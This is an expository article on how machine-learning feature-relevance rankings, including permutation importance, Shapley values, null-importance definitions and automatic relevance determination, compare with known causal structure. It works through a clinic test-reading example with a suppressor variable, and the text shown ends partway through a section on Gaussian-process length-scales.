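# Checking feature-relevance rankings against known causal structure

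## Features, trained models and causal graphs

A relevance ranking orders the inputs of a predictive model by how much each one matters. Analysts compute such rankings for models of disease, loan default, reoffending and gene activity, and can choose from many methods. Some methods, mostly Bayesian ones, also attach a probability to the ranking. The methods rely on different definitions of "matters". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that the word "importance" covers several fundamentally different notions. The correct ranking is unknown for real data, so researchers often test a method on artificial data generated from a process with known causes.

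### Models, features and scores

A feature is one input variable of a model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether critical-care patients will die. The features are facts about each patient, such as age and pre-existing conditions, and the outcome is death or survival. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its outputs come close to the outcomes in a set of past cases. The result is a trained model, a fixed function $f$ that turns a list of feature values into a prediction.

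A ranking method scores every feature, and sorting the features by score gives the ranking. Some scores are global, with one number per feature for the whole model. Others are local and differ from patient to patient.

Bayesian models add probabilities. Instead of settling on a single value for a parameter $\theta$, the analyst starts from a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the values that $\theta$ might have, and updates it on the data with Bayes' rule:

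$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\text{data})}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the model's unknowns given the data. If a feature's weight has a 95% posterior probability of lying between 0.9 and 1.1, the analyst can be fairly sure that the weight is not zero, provided the model's assumptions hold. The posterior also gives probabilities for statements about order, such as "age has a larger weight than blood pressure", which Bayesian ranking methods use.

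Scientists want rankings because they have more candidates than they can study. Weisberg, Pontes and Thoma (2018), in *Testing for Feature Relevance*, describe genomic studies of at most a few hundred people that aim to find a "signature" of roughly 10 to 100 genes that predicts the outcome well. Auditors want to know whether a model depends on something it should not. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they studied a range of other models that predict its scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors.

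Engineers use relevance scores to look for shortcuts, meaning features that predict the outcome in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Haufe and colleagues cite a case in which the scores helped researchers find one such shortcut, a watermark on the images. A hospital might instead use the top-ranked features in its mortality model to look for something to treat, assuming that treatment would change the patient's chances as well as the model's output. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the data were generated, and a trained model contains no record of that.

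### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows which variables directly influence which. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ makes $X$ a parent of $Y$, and $Y$ a child of $X$. A variable with arrows into two others is their common cause. Common causes are a familiar source of error, because they can make two variables rise and fall together when neither has any effect on the other. (Statisticians call this confounding.)

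Behind the arrows stand equations. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, introduces them with a disease and its symptom. Let $x$ be the severity of the disease and $y$ the severity of the symptom:

$$y = \beta x + u$$

Here $u$ stands for everything else that affects the symptom. A structural equation describes a process with a direction, in which the disease and the other influences come first and the symptom results from them. The arrow in the graph records this direction. Rearranging the equation as $x = (y - u)/\beta$ is valid algebra, but it does not mean that the symptom produces the disease. As Pearl stresses, the strong assumptions in such a graph lie in its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the influence is zero, while including one only allows for an influence, whose size the data may then determine.

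A set of these equations, one per variable, forms a structural causal model. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's parents and a noise term, and the noise terms are mutually independent. Anyone who has the equations can run them in order to generate as much data as they like.

They can also intervene, which means setting a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Intervening on $X$ replaces its equation with $X = x$, leaves every other equation unchanged, and removes the arrows into $X$ from the graph. Pearl writes this as $do(x)$. By contrast, observing that $X = x$ changes no equations and only selects the cases in which $X$ happened to take that value.

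The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a numerical example in which being overweight predicts heart disease but has no effect on it. Half of an imaginary population exercises, and those people are never overweight and never develop heart disease. Among those who do not exercise, some are overweight and a third develop heart disease, independently of each other. The overall rate of heart disease is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among overweight people the rate is 1/3, because none of them exercise. If an intervention made everyone overweight, exercise habits would not change, and the overall rate would still be 1/6.

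The textbook then reverses one arrow, so that weight influences exercise. Only overweight people take up exercise, and half of them do. In that population, observing overweight and setting it give the same rate, 1/6. Whether an observed probability can be used as the result of an intervention therefore depends on the graph, and the graph has to come from a source other than the probabilities. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise write in *Causal Inference* that their whole field needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Pearl notes that the influence of a Bayesian prior on statistical parameters tends to fade as data accumulate, while the influence of causal assumptions remains substantial at any sample size. A posterior distribution can therefore become very narrow around a ranking that is unrelated to causes.

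### Permutation importance and the Shapley value

Two scores will come up repeatedly. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, so that each case gets a value belonging to some other case. With squared error it is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X^{(j)}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

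where $X^{(j)}$ stands for the features after the shuffling of feature $j$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this difference; Fisher and colleagues define their "model reliance" as the ratio of the two errors, which has no value when the original error is zero.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For a model, the players are the features $F$ and the payoff $v(A)$ is the output to expect when only the features in the subset $A$ are known. A feature's score is its average contribution over all subsets that it could join:

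$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{j\}) - v(A)\big]$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that takes $v(A)$ to be the model's expected output given the values of the features in $A$ for one particular case. This expectation is hard to compute, so a common approximation treats the features as independent. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the score is then $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$.

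### The test-reading example

Suppose that a clinic wants to predict the severity of a disease. Four quantities come first, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1: a patient's exposure to some harmful substance ($C$), other influences on the disease ($E$), the drift of the clinic's measuring instrument ($D$), and a variable that has nothing to do with any of this ($N$). Two equations produce the rest:

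$$Y = C + E, \qquad S = Y + D$$

$Y$ is the severity, and $S$ is the test reading, which equals the severity plus the instrument's drift, $D$. In the graph, $C$ and $E$ point to $Y$, $Y$ and $D$ point to $S$, and $N$ has no connections. The clinic logs $D$ but has no record of $E$, so the model must predict $Y$ from the features $C$, $S$, $D$ and $N$.

The best possible predictor is

$$f = S - D$$

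The model $S - D$ predicts severity exactly, because $S - D = Y + D - D = Y$. It gives zero weight to exposure, the only feature that causes the disease. Exposure can still help predict severity. On its own it leaves a mean squared error of 1, compared with 2 for guessing the average severity every time. The test reading alone leaves 2/3, and adding exposure reduces that to 1/2. The reading and the drift together leave no error, so exposure can't improve the prediction once the model has both.

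Drift has no correlation with severity, and a model with drift as its only feature could do no better than guess. But once the reading is known, drift determines severity. Among patients whose reading is 3, those with a drift of 2 have a severity of 1, and those with a drift of −1 have a severity of 4. A feature like this, which is unrelated to the outcome on its own but can improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues use a two-feature version, in which the first feature contains a signal hidden by a distractor and the second records only the distractor. Haufe and colleagues imagine a less artificial case, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need age to subtract the baseline.

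Suppressors are easy to overlook. Weisberg and colleagues list three ways a feature can be linked to the outcome: it lies on the causal path, something on that path influences it, or a third variable connects it to the path. They argue that a feature with none of these links can add no real predictive value, whatever other features it is combined with. Drift has none of them, yet it removes the remaining error. The list omits features that share an effect with the outcome. Drift is one such feature, because drift and severity both affect the test reading.

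The table gives the basic numbers. They, and the other figures for this example, are calculations made for this text.

| Feature | Correlation with severity | Rise in squared error when permuted | Change in severity if someone raises the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, $C$ | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Test reading, $S$ | 0.82 | 6 | 0 |
| Drift, $D$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrelated variable, $N$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

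The permutation figures come from shuffling one feature at a time. Shuffling the test reading replaces each patient's reading with another patient's, $S'$, and the error becomes $Y - (S' - D) = Y + D - S'$. These three terms are independent, with variances 2, 1 and 3, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 6. Shuffling the drift leaves an error of $D' - D$, with variance 2. Exposure and the unrelated variable do not appear in $f$, so shuffling them does not change the error.

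Shapley values depend on whether they are computed with the independence approximation or with exact conditional expectations. Take a patient with $C = 1$, $E = 1$ and $D = -1.5$, whose severity is 2 and whose reading is 0.5. Under the independence approximation, the scores are 0.5 for the reading, 1.5 for the drift and 0 for the other two features, so drift ranks first. With exact conditional expectations, they are about 0.74 for the reading, 0.69 for the drift and 0.57 for exposure. Exposure gets a nonzero score even though $f$ does not contain it, because knowing a patient's exposure changes the expected output.

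Two claims about such scores, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among those that have appeared in published applied papers, are false for this patient under the independence approximation. The first is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, but raising the reading by 1 in the model's input changes the prediction by 1, not by 0.5. The second is that a higher-scoring feature matters more "for the underlying phenomenon", but drift, the top feature, has no effect on anybody's disease.

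No other method could recover the causes from the same data either. Suppose that severity came first, with variance 2, and exposure followed from it as $C = Y/2$ plus independent noise of variance 1/2 (perhaps sicker people move closer to the source). Every variance and correlation among $C$, $Y$, $S$, $D$ and $N$ would be the same as before, so with normal distributions the data would look the same in every respect. The best predictor would still be $S - D$, but none of the four features would cause the disease, and cutting exposure would not reduce its severity.

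The word "use" needs a definition. If the instrument drifts by one more unit, the reading also rises by one, and the output of $f$ doesn't change. If an analyst raises only the drift value in the model's input by one, the output falls by one. Because of examples like this, Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. One clear definition is that a model relies on a feature if editing that feature in the input, with the other features held fixed, changes the output. By this definition, $f$ relies on both the reading and the drift.

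Any ranking can therefore be judged separately on whether it shows what the trained model uses and whether it shows what causes the outcome. The clinic's model uses the test reading and the drift, but exposure causes the outcome.

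## What it means for a feature to be relevant

A feature can matter in several ways: for instance, a model may use it, or it may cause the outcome, be correlated with the outcome, or carry information that no other feature carries. Raskutti and colleagues make each meaning precise by defining a null importance, the condition under which a feature does not matter in that sense, much as a null hypothesis in statistics is the condition that an effect is absent. They define five of these nulls. In the test-reading example, only the unrelated variable has the same status under all five.

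### The five nulls

Write $X_j$ for the feature in question and $X_{-j}$ for all the other features together.

The functional null concerns only the trained model. It holds if changing $x_j$ while the other inputs stay fixed never changes the output, so that some function $g$ of the other features gives the same predictions everywhere:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x$$

If a feature fails this null, the model relies on it. The definition does not involve the data, so the unrelated variable would be functionally relevant if a chance pattern in the training cases left it with a tiny weight. Local versions of the null require only that the output stay constant near one case, or that the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ be zero there. For example, if a model adds risk for every year of age past 60 and otherwise ignores age, then age is locally null for a patient of 40, but not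 globally null.

The marginal statistical null holds if the feature and the outcome are independent when the other features are ignored. In terms of mutual information, which is zero exactly when learning one variable tells an observer nothing about the other, it is

$$I(X_j; Y) = 0$$

The conditional statistical null holds if the feature adds nothing for an observer who already knows all the other features:

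$$I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$$

(Under suitable assumptions, the features that fail this null make up the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set that makes all other features redundant.)

The risk-based null is about achievable accuracy. A model's risk is its expected loss on new cases, such as its mean squared error. Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can reach without $X_j$. The null is

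$$R^*_{-j} - R^* = 0$$

To estimate this difference, an analyst trains a second model without the feature. Permutation importance, by contrast, leaves the original model as it is.

Finally, the causal null holds if no intervention on the feature changes the distribution of the outcome:

$$P(Y \mid do(X_j = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = x')) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Raskutti and colleagues point out that researchers on algorithmic fairness already use several of these definitions under other names. In fairness research, the feature is a protected attribute such as race, and the model's prediction replaces the outcome. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of race, which is a marginal null. Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome, a conditional null. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on race leave the distribution of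 predictions unchanged, a causal null. A finding that race is "unimportant" to a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states which null was tested.

### Verdicts for the test-reading example

The table gives the verdicts for the model $f = S - D$, with squared error as the loss.

| Feature | Functional | Marginal | Conditional | Risk-based (cost of dropping it) | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
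| Exposure, $C$ | null | relevant | null | null (0) | relevant |
| Test reading, $S$ | relevant | relevant | relevant | relevant (1) | null |
| Drift, $D$ | relevant | null | relevant | relevant (0.5) | null |
| Unrelated variable, $N$ | null | null | null | null (0) | null |

Without the test reading, exposure is the only useful feature left, and the error rises from 0 to 1, the variance of the unrecorded influences $E$. Dropping the drift costs less. The difference between the reading and the exposure, $S - C$, equals $E + D$. These two parts have the same variance, so the best guess at $E$ is half of the difference, and the best model becomes

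$$C + \frac{S - C}{2} = \frac{C + S}{2}$$

with a mean squared error of 1/2. Exposure had no weight in the original model, and in this one it has as much weight as the reading. Dropping exposure as well would now cost another 1/6. Exposure is therefore null in the functional, conditional and risk-based columns only as long as the clinic keeps its drift log.

The permutation scores were 6 for the reading and 2 for the drift, much higher than their refitting scores of 1 and 0.5. They were higher because shuffling feeds false values to a model that cannot adjust, while a refitted model uses exposure to make up part of the loss.

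### When the nulls agree

The functional, conditional and risk-based columns match in every row, and the marginal and causal columns differ only for the test reading. Raskutti and colleagues prove four lemmas about when two nulls coincide, and these explain both patterns.

The functional and conditional nulls coincide if the outcome is an exact function of the features, $Y = f(X)$, and no feature is redundant, meaning that the other features never fix its value. There are also two technical conditions, on the smoothness of $f$ and on how the feature varies given the others. If the outcome were noisy, a feature might affect the spread of outcomes but not their average. It would then be conditionally relevant, but a model of the average would not depend on it.

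Non-redundancy rules out features that are conditionally null only because another feature duplicates them. Suppose the clinic logs the drift twice, as $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the trained model is $S - \tfrac{1}{2}D_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D_2$. Editing either entry changes the output, so the model relies on both, but each is conditionally null because the other contains the same information. The original example has no such copies and its outcome equals $S - D$ exactly, so the two columns must agree.

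For the conditional and risk-based nulls to coincide, the class of models must be rich enough and the loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is the true distribution. Squared error depends only on the forecast's average, so it misses a feature that affects only the spread. Another of their examples shows why the class must be rich. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, with $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_2$. $X_1$ determines $X_2$, so $X_2$ is conditionally null. But if the analyst allows only linear models, the best line without $X_2$ is flat, and the expected squared error rises from 0 to 4/45. With a more flexible class that includes $X_1^2$, dropping $X_2$ would not raise the error. In the test-reading example all the variables are normal, so linear models and squared error are sufficient.

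Randomisation links the marginal null to the causal one. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, people with different values do not differ systematically in other ways, so any association with the outcome must come from the feature's effect. The lemma also requires that people respond to an assigned value as they would to the intervention, and that every value under study can occur. Exposure, drift and the unrelated variable are in effect randomised, since each arises independently of everything else that affects severity. The test reading fails this condition because severity produces it. If the clinic replaced its readings with random numbers, those numbers would not be associated with severity, and the marginal verdict would match the causal one.

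The last lemma connects the marginal and conditional nulls, but in one direction only. If a feature is independent of all the others and is conditionally null, it is also marginally null. Exposure is conditionally null and marginally relevant, which is possible because it is correlated with the reading. The reverse implication fails even for independent features. Toss two fair coins and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of them lands heads, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. Knowing one coin leaves $Y$ at fifty-fifty, so each coin is marginally null. Knowing both settles $Y$, so neither is conditionally null. To rule out such cases, an analyst must also assume that the features do not interact in this way. (The paper prints a separate example of the same point that does not work. It sets $Y = X_1$, so nobody who knows $X_1$ has anything left to learn about $Y$ from $X_2$.)

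XOR is also a problem for the causal null, because a coin is causally null by the definition above even though turning it over always changes $Y$. If someone sets the coin to heads and tosses the other, $Y$ is fifty-fifty, and the same is true if they set it to tails. Raskutti and colleagues nonetheless list the features of a simulated dataset of this kind as causally relevant, which fits a stricter definition that holds the other causes fixed.

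None of the lemmas links the conditional null directly to the causal one, and a cause can easily be conditionally null. If $X$ affects $Y$ only through a mediator $M$ that is among the features, then $X$ adds no information about $Y$ once $M$ is known, even though intervening on $X$ would still change $Y$.

### Which null each method targets

Raskutti and colleagues classify methods by both their target and their guarantee, because a score of zero does not always establish the null that a method targets. The table gives most of their classification. "One-way" means that a null feature always scores zero, but a feature that scores zero may still be relevant. "Exact" means that a feature scores zero if and only if it is null. These guarantees apply to ideal scores, computed without sampling error.

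| Method | What it computes | Null it targets | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Linear association with the outcome | Marginal | One-way |
| Mutual information | Any association with the outcome | Marginal | Exact |
| Knockoffs | Comparison of each feature with a synthetic copy | Conditional | Limit on false discoveries |
| Generalised covariance measure | Covariance of feature and outcome after subtracting what the other features predict | Conditional | One-way |
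| LOCO (leave one covariate out) | Rise in error after refitting without the feature | Risk-based | Exact |
| Risk-based Shapley value | Average fall in error when the feature joins a subset | Risk-based | None |
| Causal Shapley value | Average change in expected output under interventions | Causal, for the model's output | One-way |
| Saliency map | Gradient of the output at one case | Local functional | One-way |
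| Integrated gradients | Gradient accumulated on a path from a baseline input | Functional, along the path | One-way |
| Mean decrease in impurity | Total improvement from a tree model's splits on the feature | Unclear | None |

The risk-based Shapley value has no guarantee because it averages over subsets of features, including subsets that lack the feature that would make another redundant. In the test-reading example, it is about 1.19 for the reading, 0.53 for exposure and 0.28 for drift. Exposure outranks drift, even though dropping exposure doesn't increase the risk and dropping drift increases it by 0.5. MinShap, a recent variant that takes the smallest contribution instead of the average, avoids this problem if a feature that adds nothing to one subset also adds nothing to any larger subset. Drift violates that condition because it adds nothing on its own but is valuable alongside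 the reading, so its MinShap score is zero despite its value.

Permutation importance is missing from the classification. Raskutti and colleagues mention it alongside LOCO when they define risk-based relevance, but group it with the functional methods in their simulations. The second grouping seems better because, with the duplicated drift log, shuffling one copy raises the error by 0.5, while refitting without that copy leaves the error unchanged.

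The simulations used ten artificial data-generating processes, each with 18 features, 12 of which were independent noise. Where a method needed a prediction function, the researchers mostly supplied the true one to keep training errors from affecting the comparison, but LOCO and the other risk-based methods still had to fit models. In one dataset, every feature that affected the outcome had a noisy copy. Correlation assigned importance to the copies, which are relevant only in the marginal sense, while knockoffs reduced their scores to zero, more reliably as the sample grew. In another, features formed chains in which each one influenced the next, and SAGE, a risk-based Shapley method, assigned importance to features that were redundant given the last one in the chain. Permutation importance and integrated gradients identified the same features as relevant in all ten datasets, even though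 only integrated gradients has a formal guarantee in the classification.

LOCO did worse than its exact guarantee might suggest. When features came in nearly identical pairs, dropping either one barely changed the error, so the scores of the relevant features were no larger than the estimation noise on the irrelevant ones. LOCO also missed interactions because the fitted models estimated them badly. The main results are for 500 cases, but the researchers saw the same trends with 5,000.

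Methods disagree along similar lines on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to distinguish two types of breast tumour using 300 molecular measurements from 461 samples. The features were heavily correlated. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, because the predicted probability changes abruptly as its level varies, but knockoffs found no conditional dependence. Conversely, knockoffs scored one microRNA highest, although the model's average output barely changed with it. MinShap scored all 300 features at zero. There is no ground truth for these tumours, so the disagreement does not show that any of the methods is wrong, but the choice of method would affect which molecule a laboratory studied next.

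### The dispute over suppressors

Drift is functionally, conditionally and risk-relevant, but it is marginally and causally null. Researchers disagree about what score such a feature should get.

Haufe and colleagues argue that every marginally null feature must score zero. Their criterion, the statistical association property, is that a method marks a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the outcome. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions.

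The argument depends on what people infer from a high score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a case like that of blood pressure and age, in which a disease is equally common in both sexes but the baseline of its marker differs between them. A clinician who sees sex ranked near the top may conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from its other inputs.

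A suppressor's score can also be large. In their 2023 analysis, Wilming and colleagues work this out for a more general form of their two-feature example. The noise has standard deviation $s_1$ in the first feature, which contains the signal, and $s_2$ in the second, the suppressor, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear classifier then satisfy

$$\frac{|w_2|}{|w_1|} = \frac{|c|\, s_1}{s_2}$$

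so the suppressor gets the larger weight whenever $|c|\,s_1 > s_2$. Its permutation importance is above zero whenever the noises are correlated at all.

The 2021 paper also contains a benchmark for testing methods against the criterion. Wilming and colleagues generated 8 × 8 pixel images, with each pixel as one feature, by adding a class pattern, a distractor pattern and correlated noise. The class pattern covers parts of the upper left and lower left of the image, and the distractor covers parts of the upper left and upper right. Pixels in the upper right therefore contain no information about the class, but a classifier can use them to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. Accuracy was near perfect at the highest signal strength.

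They define the correct answer as the set of pixels in the class pattern. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from this set outscores a randomly chosen pixel outside it (the AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Permutation importance, the closely related model reliance, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, all levelled off near 0.6. SHAP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached 1 at the highest signal strength. Permutation importance and model reliance gave lower scores to the lower left, which contains only class signal, than to the upper right, which contains only the distractor.

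The leading methods succeed partly because of how the benchmark defines relevance. Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, $\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X))$, and the relevant pixels are exactly the ones that covary with the class. Someone who wanted to know which pixels the classifier relies on would count many of the supposed errors in the upper right as correct. Wilming and colleagues do not claim their numbers hold universally, and they say the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate. In the test-reading example, Pattern gives 2 to the reading, 1 to exposure and 0 to both drift and the unrelated variable. Drift gets the zero that Haufe and colleagues want, but exposure gets a positive score even though the model ignores it.

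The main reply is that the model does use the suppressor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines a faithful score as one that reflects what the model does, and one common test removes the top-scoring features and measures the drop in the prediction. By this standard, giving drift a score of zero is a mistake, and it could be a serious one. If the drift log broke and recorded only zeros while the instrument kept drifting, the model's squared error would rise from 0 to 1, and whoever maintains the model should know that. Relying on a suppressor is still different from relying on a shortcut, as *Feature salience* (2026) points out, and a model trained to suppress unwanted variation does not necessarily get worse on data that lack it. If the clinic bought an instrument that never drifted, $S - D$ would still predict severity exactly.

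Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and they write that most existing methods are designed to find that set. But they object that a regulator or a physician needs to know what role a feature plays, which depends on how the data arose. They also reject removal tests as evidence that a score is correct for these other purposes, because removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, so a method that scores suppressors as relevant will pass.

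Interactions are a more serious problem for the criterion. In the XOR example, each coin is independent of the outcome, so both would have to score zero, although together they determine the outcome completely. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that scoring features one at a time avoids crediting irrelevant ones but misses information that exists only in combinations. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention unknown interactions between genes among the things rankings are supposed to help discover. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the information in non-linear tasks may lie in the dependencies between features, and left a definition for such cases to future work. Later methods, including the one in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), try to avoid crediting suppressors in non-linear models, but no method can satisfy the criterion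 and also credit the two coins.

Importance measures also disagree about features that have predictive signal but add nothing to the others. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) requires such a feature to score above zero, whereas LOCO gives it zero. The paper cautions that a positive score is not evidence that the feature would improve predictions once the others are available.

In 2021, Wilming and colleagues suggested a compromise of keeping only the features that are both associated with the outcome and marked as important by a conventional method. If that method were permutation importance, the clinic would keep only the test reading, an effect of the disease, and discard exposure, the one recorded cause.

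## Automatic relevance determination and inclusion probabilities

Most of the scores covered so far come from analysing a finished model, but automatic relevance determination (ARD) learns a score for each feature while fitting the model. David MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* (1994), and Radford Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), developed ARD for neural networks. According to Cai's *Sparsity by Default* (2026), it is still the standard way to select inputs for Gaussian processes, a family of flexible Bayesian models. Another Bayesian approach, the spike-and-slab prior, gives each feature a probability of belonging in the model.

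### One precision for each input

MacKay's paper describes his entry in a competition to predict a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water from hourly weather readings. He did not know how much weather history mattered, so he gave his networks several versions of each reading, including averages over 2.5, 24 and 72 hours. Some of these were bound to be useless. In a finite dataset, useless inputs correlate with the outcome by chance, so ordinary training gives them nonzero weights.

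Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives all the weights leaving input $j$ the same normal prior, with mean zero and a precision $\alpha_j$ (the inverse of the variance) specific to that input. A large $\alpha_j$ keeps those weights close to zero.

MacKay won the competition by a wide margin, but how much ARD contributed was less clear. When he continued training his final networks without it, their errors on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data, the networks with ARD had lower errors for electricity (64.7 against 71.2) and cooling water (0.642 against 0.668), but a higher error for heating water (0.532 against 0.495). He thought ARD had perhaps helped most by guiding his choice of inputs. For example, it marked the current humidity as irrelevant to heating water and the 72-hour average humidity as relevant.

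The mathematics is simplest for a linear model, where each feature has a single weight:

$$p(w \mid \alpha) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \alpha_j^{-1})$$

The analyst sets the precisions by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. If $y$ contains the outcomes, $X$ the feature values, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $A$ the precisions on its diagonal, the evidence is

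$$p(y \mid \alpha, \sigma^2) = \mathcal{N}(y \mid 0,\ \sigma^2 I + X A^{-1} X^\top)$$

A low precision on a useless feature spreads probability over outcomes that did not occur, which lowers the evidence. Raising the precision recovers that probability, so the analyst does not need to tune a penalty by trial and error.

No formula gives all the best precisions at once, so the algorithm updates them repeatedly. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, uses MacKay's rule:

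$$\alpha_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{1 - \alpha_j v_j}{m_j^2}$$

Here $m_j$ and $v_j$ are the posterior mean and variance of the weight under the current precisions. The numerator lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 when the data determine the weight and close to 0 when the prior does. (Tipping's relevance vector machine applies the rule to functions centred on the training cases, so it selects cases instead of features, but the algebra is the same.)

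### One update with numbers

Suppose there are 100 cases, the noise variance is 1, and the features are uncorrelated and scaled to a mean square of 1. Let $\hat{w}_j$ be the ordinary least-squares estimate of weight $j$. Its standard error is 0.1. The posterior variance is $1/(\alpha_j + 100)$ and the posterior mean is $100\,\hat{w}_j/(\alpha_j + 100)$.

Take a feature with an estimate of 0.5 and a starting precision of 1. Its posterior mean is 50/101, or about 0.495, and its posterior variance is about 0.0099. The update gives

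$$\alpha^{\text{new}} = \frac{1 - 0.0099}{0.495^2} \approx 4.04$$

The next update gives 4.16, and the precision then settles at 4.17. For a second feature, with an estimate of 0.05, the precision goes from 1 to 404, then to 2,016 and 8,464. It grows without limit, and the weight goes to zero.

Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, found the end point for one precision, with the others held fixed:

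$$\alpha_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_j^2}{q_j^2 - s_j} & \text{if } q_j^2 > s_j \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The quantity $q_j$ measures how well feature $j$ explains what the other features leave unexplained, and $s_j$ measures how much adding that feature spreads the model's probability over other possible outcomes. In the example, $s_j$ is 100 for both features, while $q_j^2$ is 2,500 for the first and 25 for the second.

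The condition for keeping a feature in the model, $q_j^2 > s_j$, is weak. With uncorrelated features and known noise, it means only that the least-squares estimate lies more than one standard error from zero. An irrelevant feature passes that test by chance in about 32% of datasets. More data does not lower this rate, because the standard error and the chance estimates shrink together. The irrelevant features that remain get small weights, so they do little harm to predictions, but anyone who treats every unpruned feature as relevant will make many false discoveries. This is one reason to combine ARD with knockoffs.

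*Efficient Network Automatic Relevance Determination* (2025) extends the closed-form rule to models that predict several outcomes at once. A feature stays if its total support across the outcomes exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of outcomes. For ten outcomes, the same calculation gives an irrelevant feature a 44% chance of staying.

In the test-reading example, ARD keeps the test reading and the drift and prunes exposure and the unrelated variable. This selection matches the conditional null, so exposure, the only recorded cause of the disease, gets an infinite precision. The weights of $S - D$ are 1 and −1, so both precisions settle near 1 and the reading and the drift tie. The tie depends on the units. If the clinic first rescales every feature to variance 1, the reading's weight becomes 1.73 and its precision 1/3, which ranks it ahead of the drift. If the clinic recorded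 severity with some error, ARD would keep exposure and the unrelated variable each in roughly a third of large datasets, with tiny weights.

### Length-scales in Gaussian processes

Neal took a different approach to the precisions. As Cai recounts, he sampled them from their posterior distribution instead of fixing them at their best values. He also proved that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows without limit, provided that the priors scale suitably. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. The usual ARD kernel is

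$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_f$ sets the overall amplitude and each feature has a length-scale $\ell_j$. If $\ell_j$ is very large, changing feature $j$ hardly affects the covariance, and the fitted function is almost flat in that direction. Analysts therefore use $1/\ell_j$ as the relevance score and again choose the length-scales by maximising the evidence.

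Cai demonstrates this with 120 cases and two inputs, of which only the first affects the outcome. The fitted length-scales are about 1.7 for the first input and 140 for the second. The second length-scale is large but finite, so the fitted function still depends very slightly on the useless input. Cai calls this effective rather than exact sparsity. An analyst who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to add a cut-off.

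The demonstration has one curved function and one flat one, so it can't show how ARD treats a relevant feature whose effect is a straight line. Under this kernel, the typical slope along feature $j$ is $\sigma_f/\ell_j$ and the typical curvature is $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma_f/\ell_j^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{typical curvature}}{\text{typical slope}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\ell_j}$$

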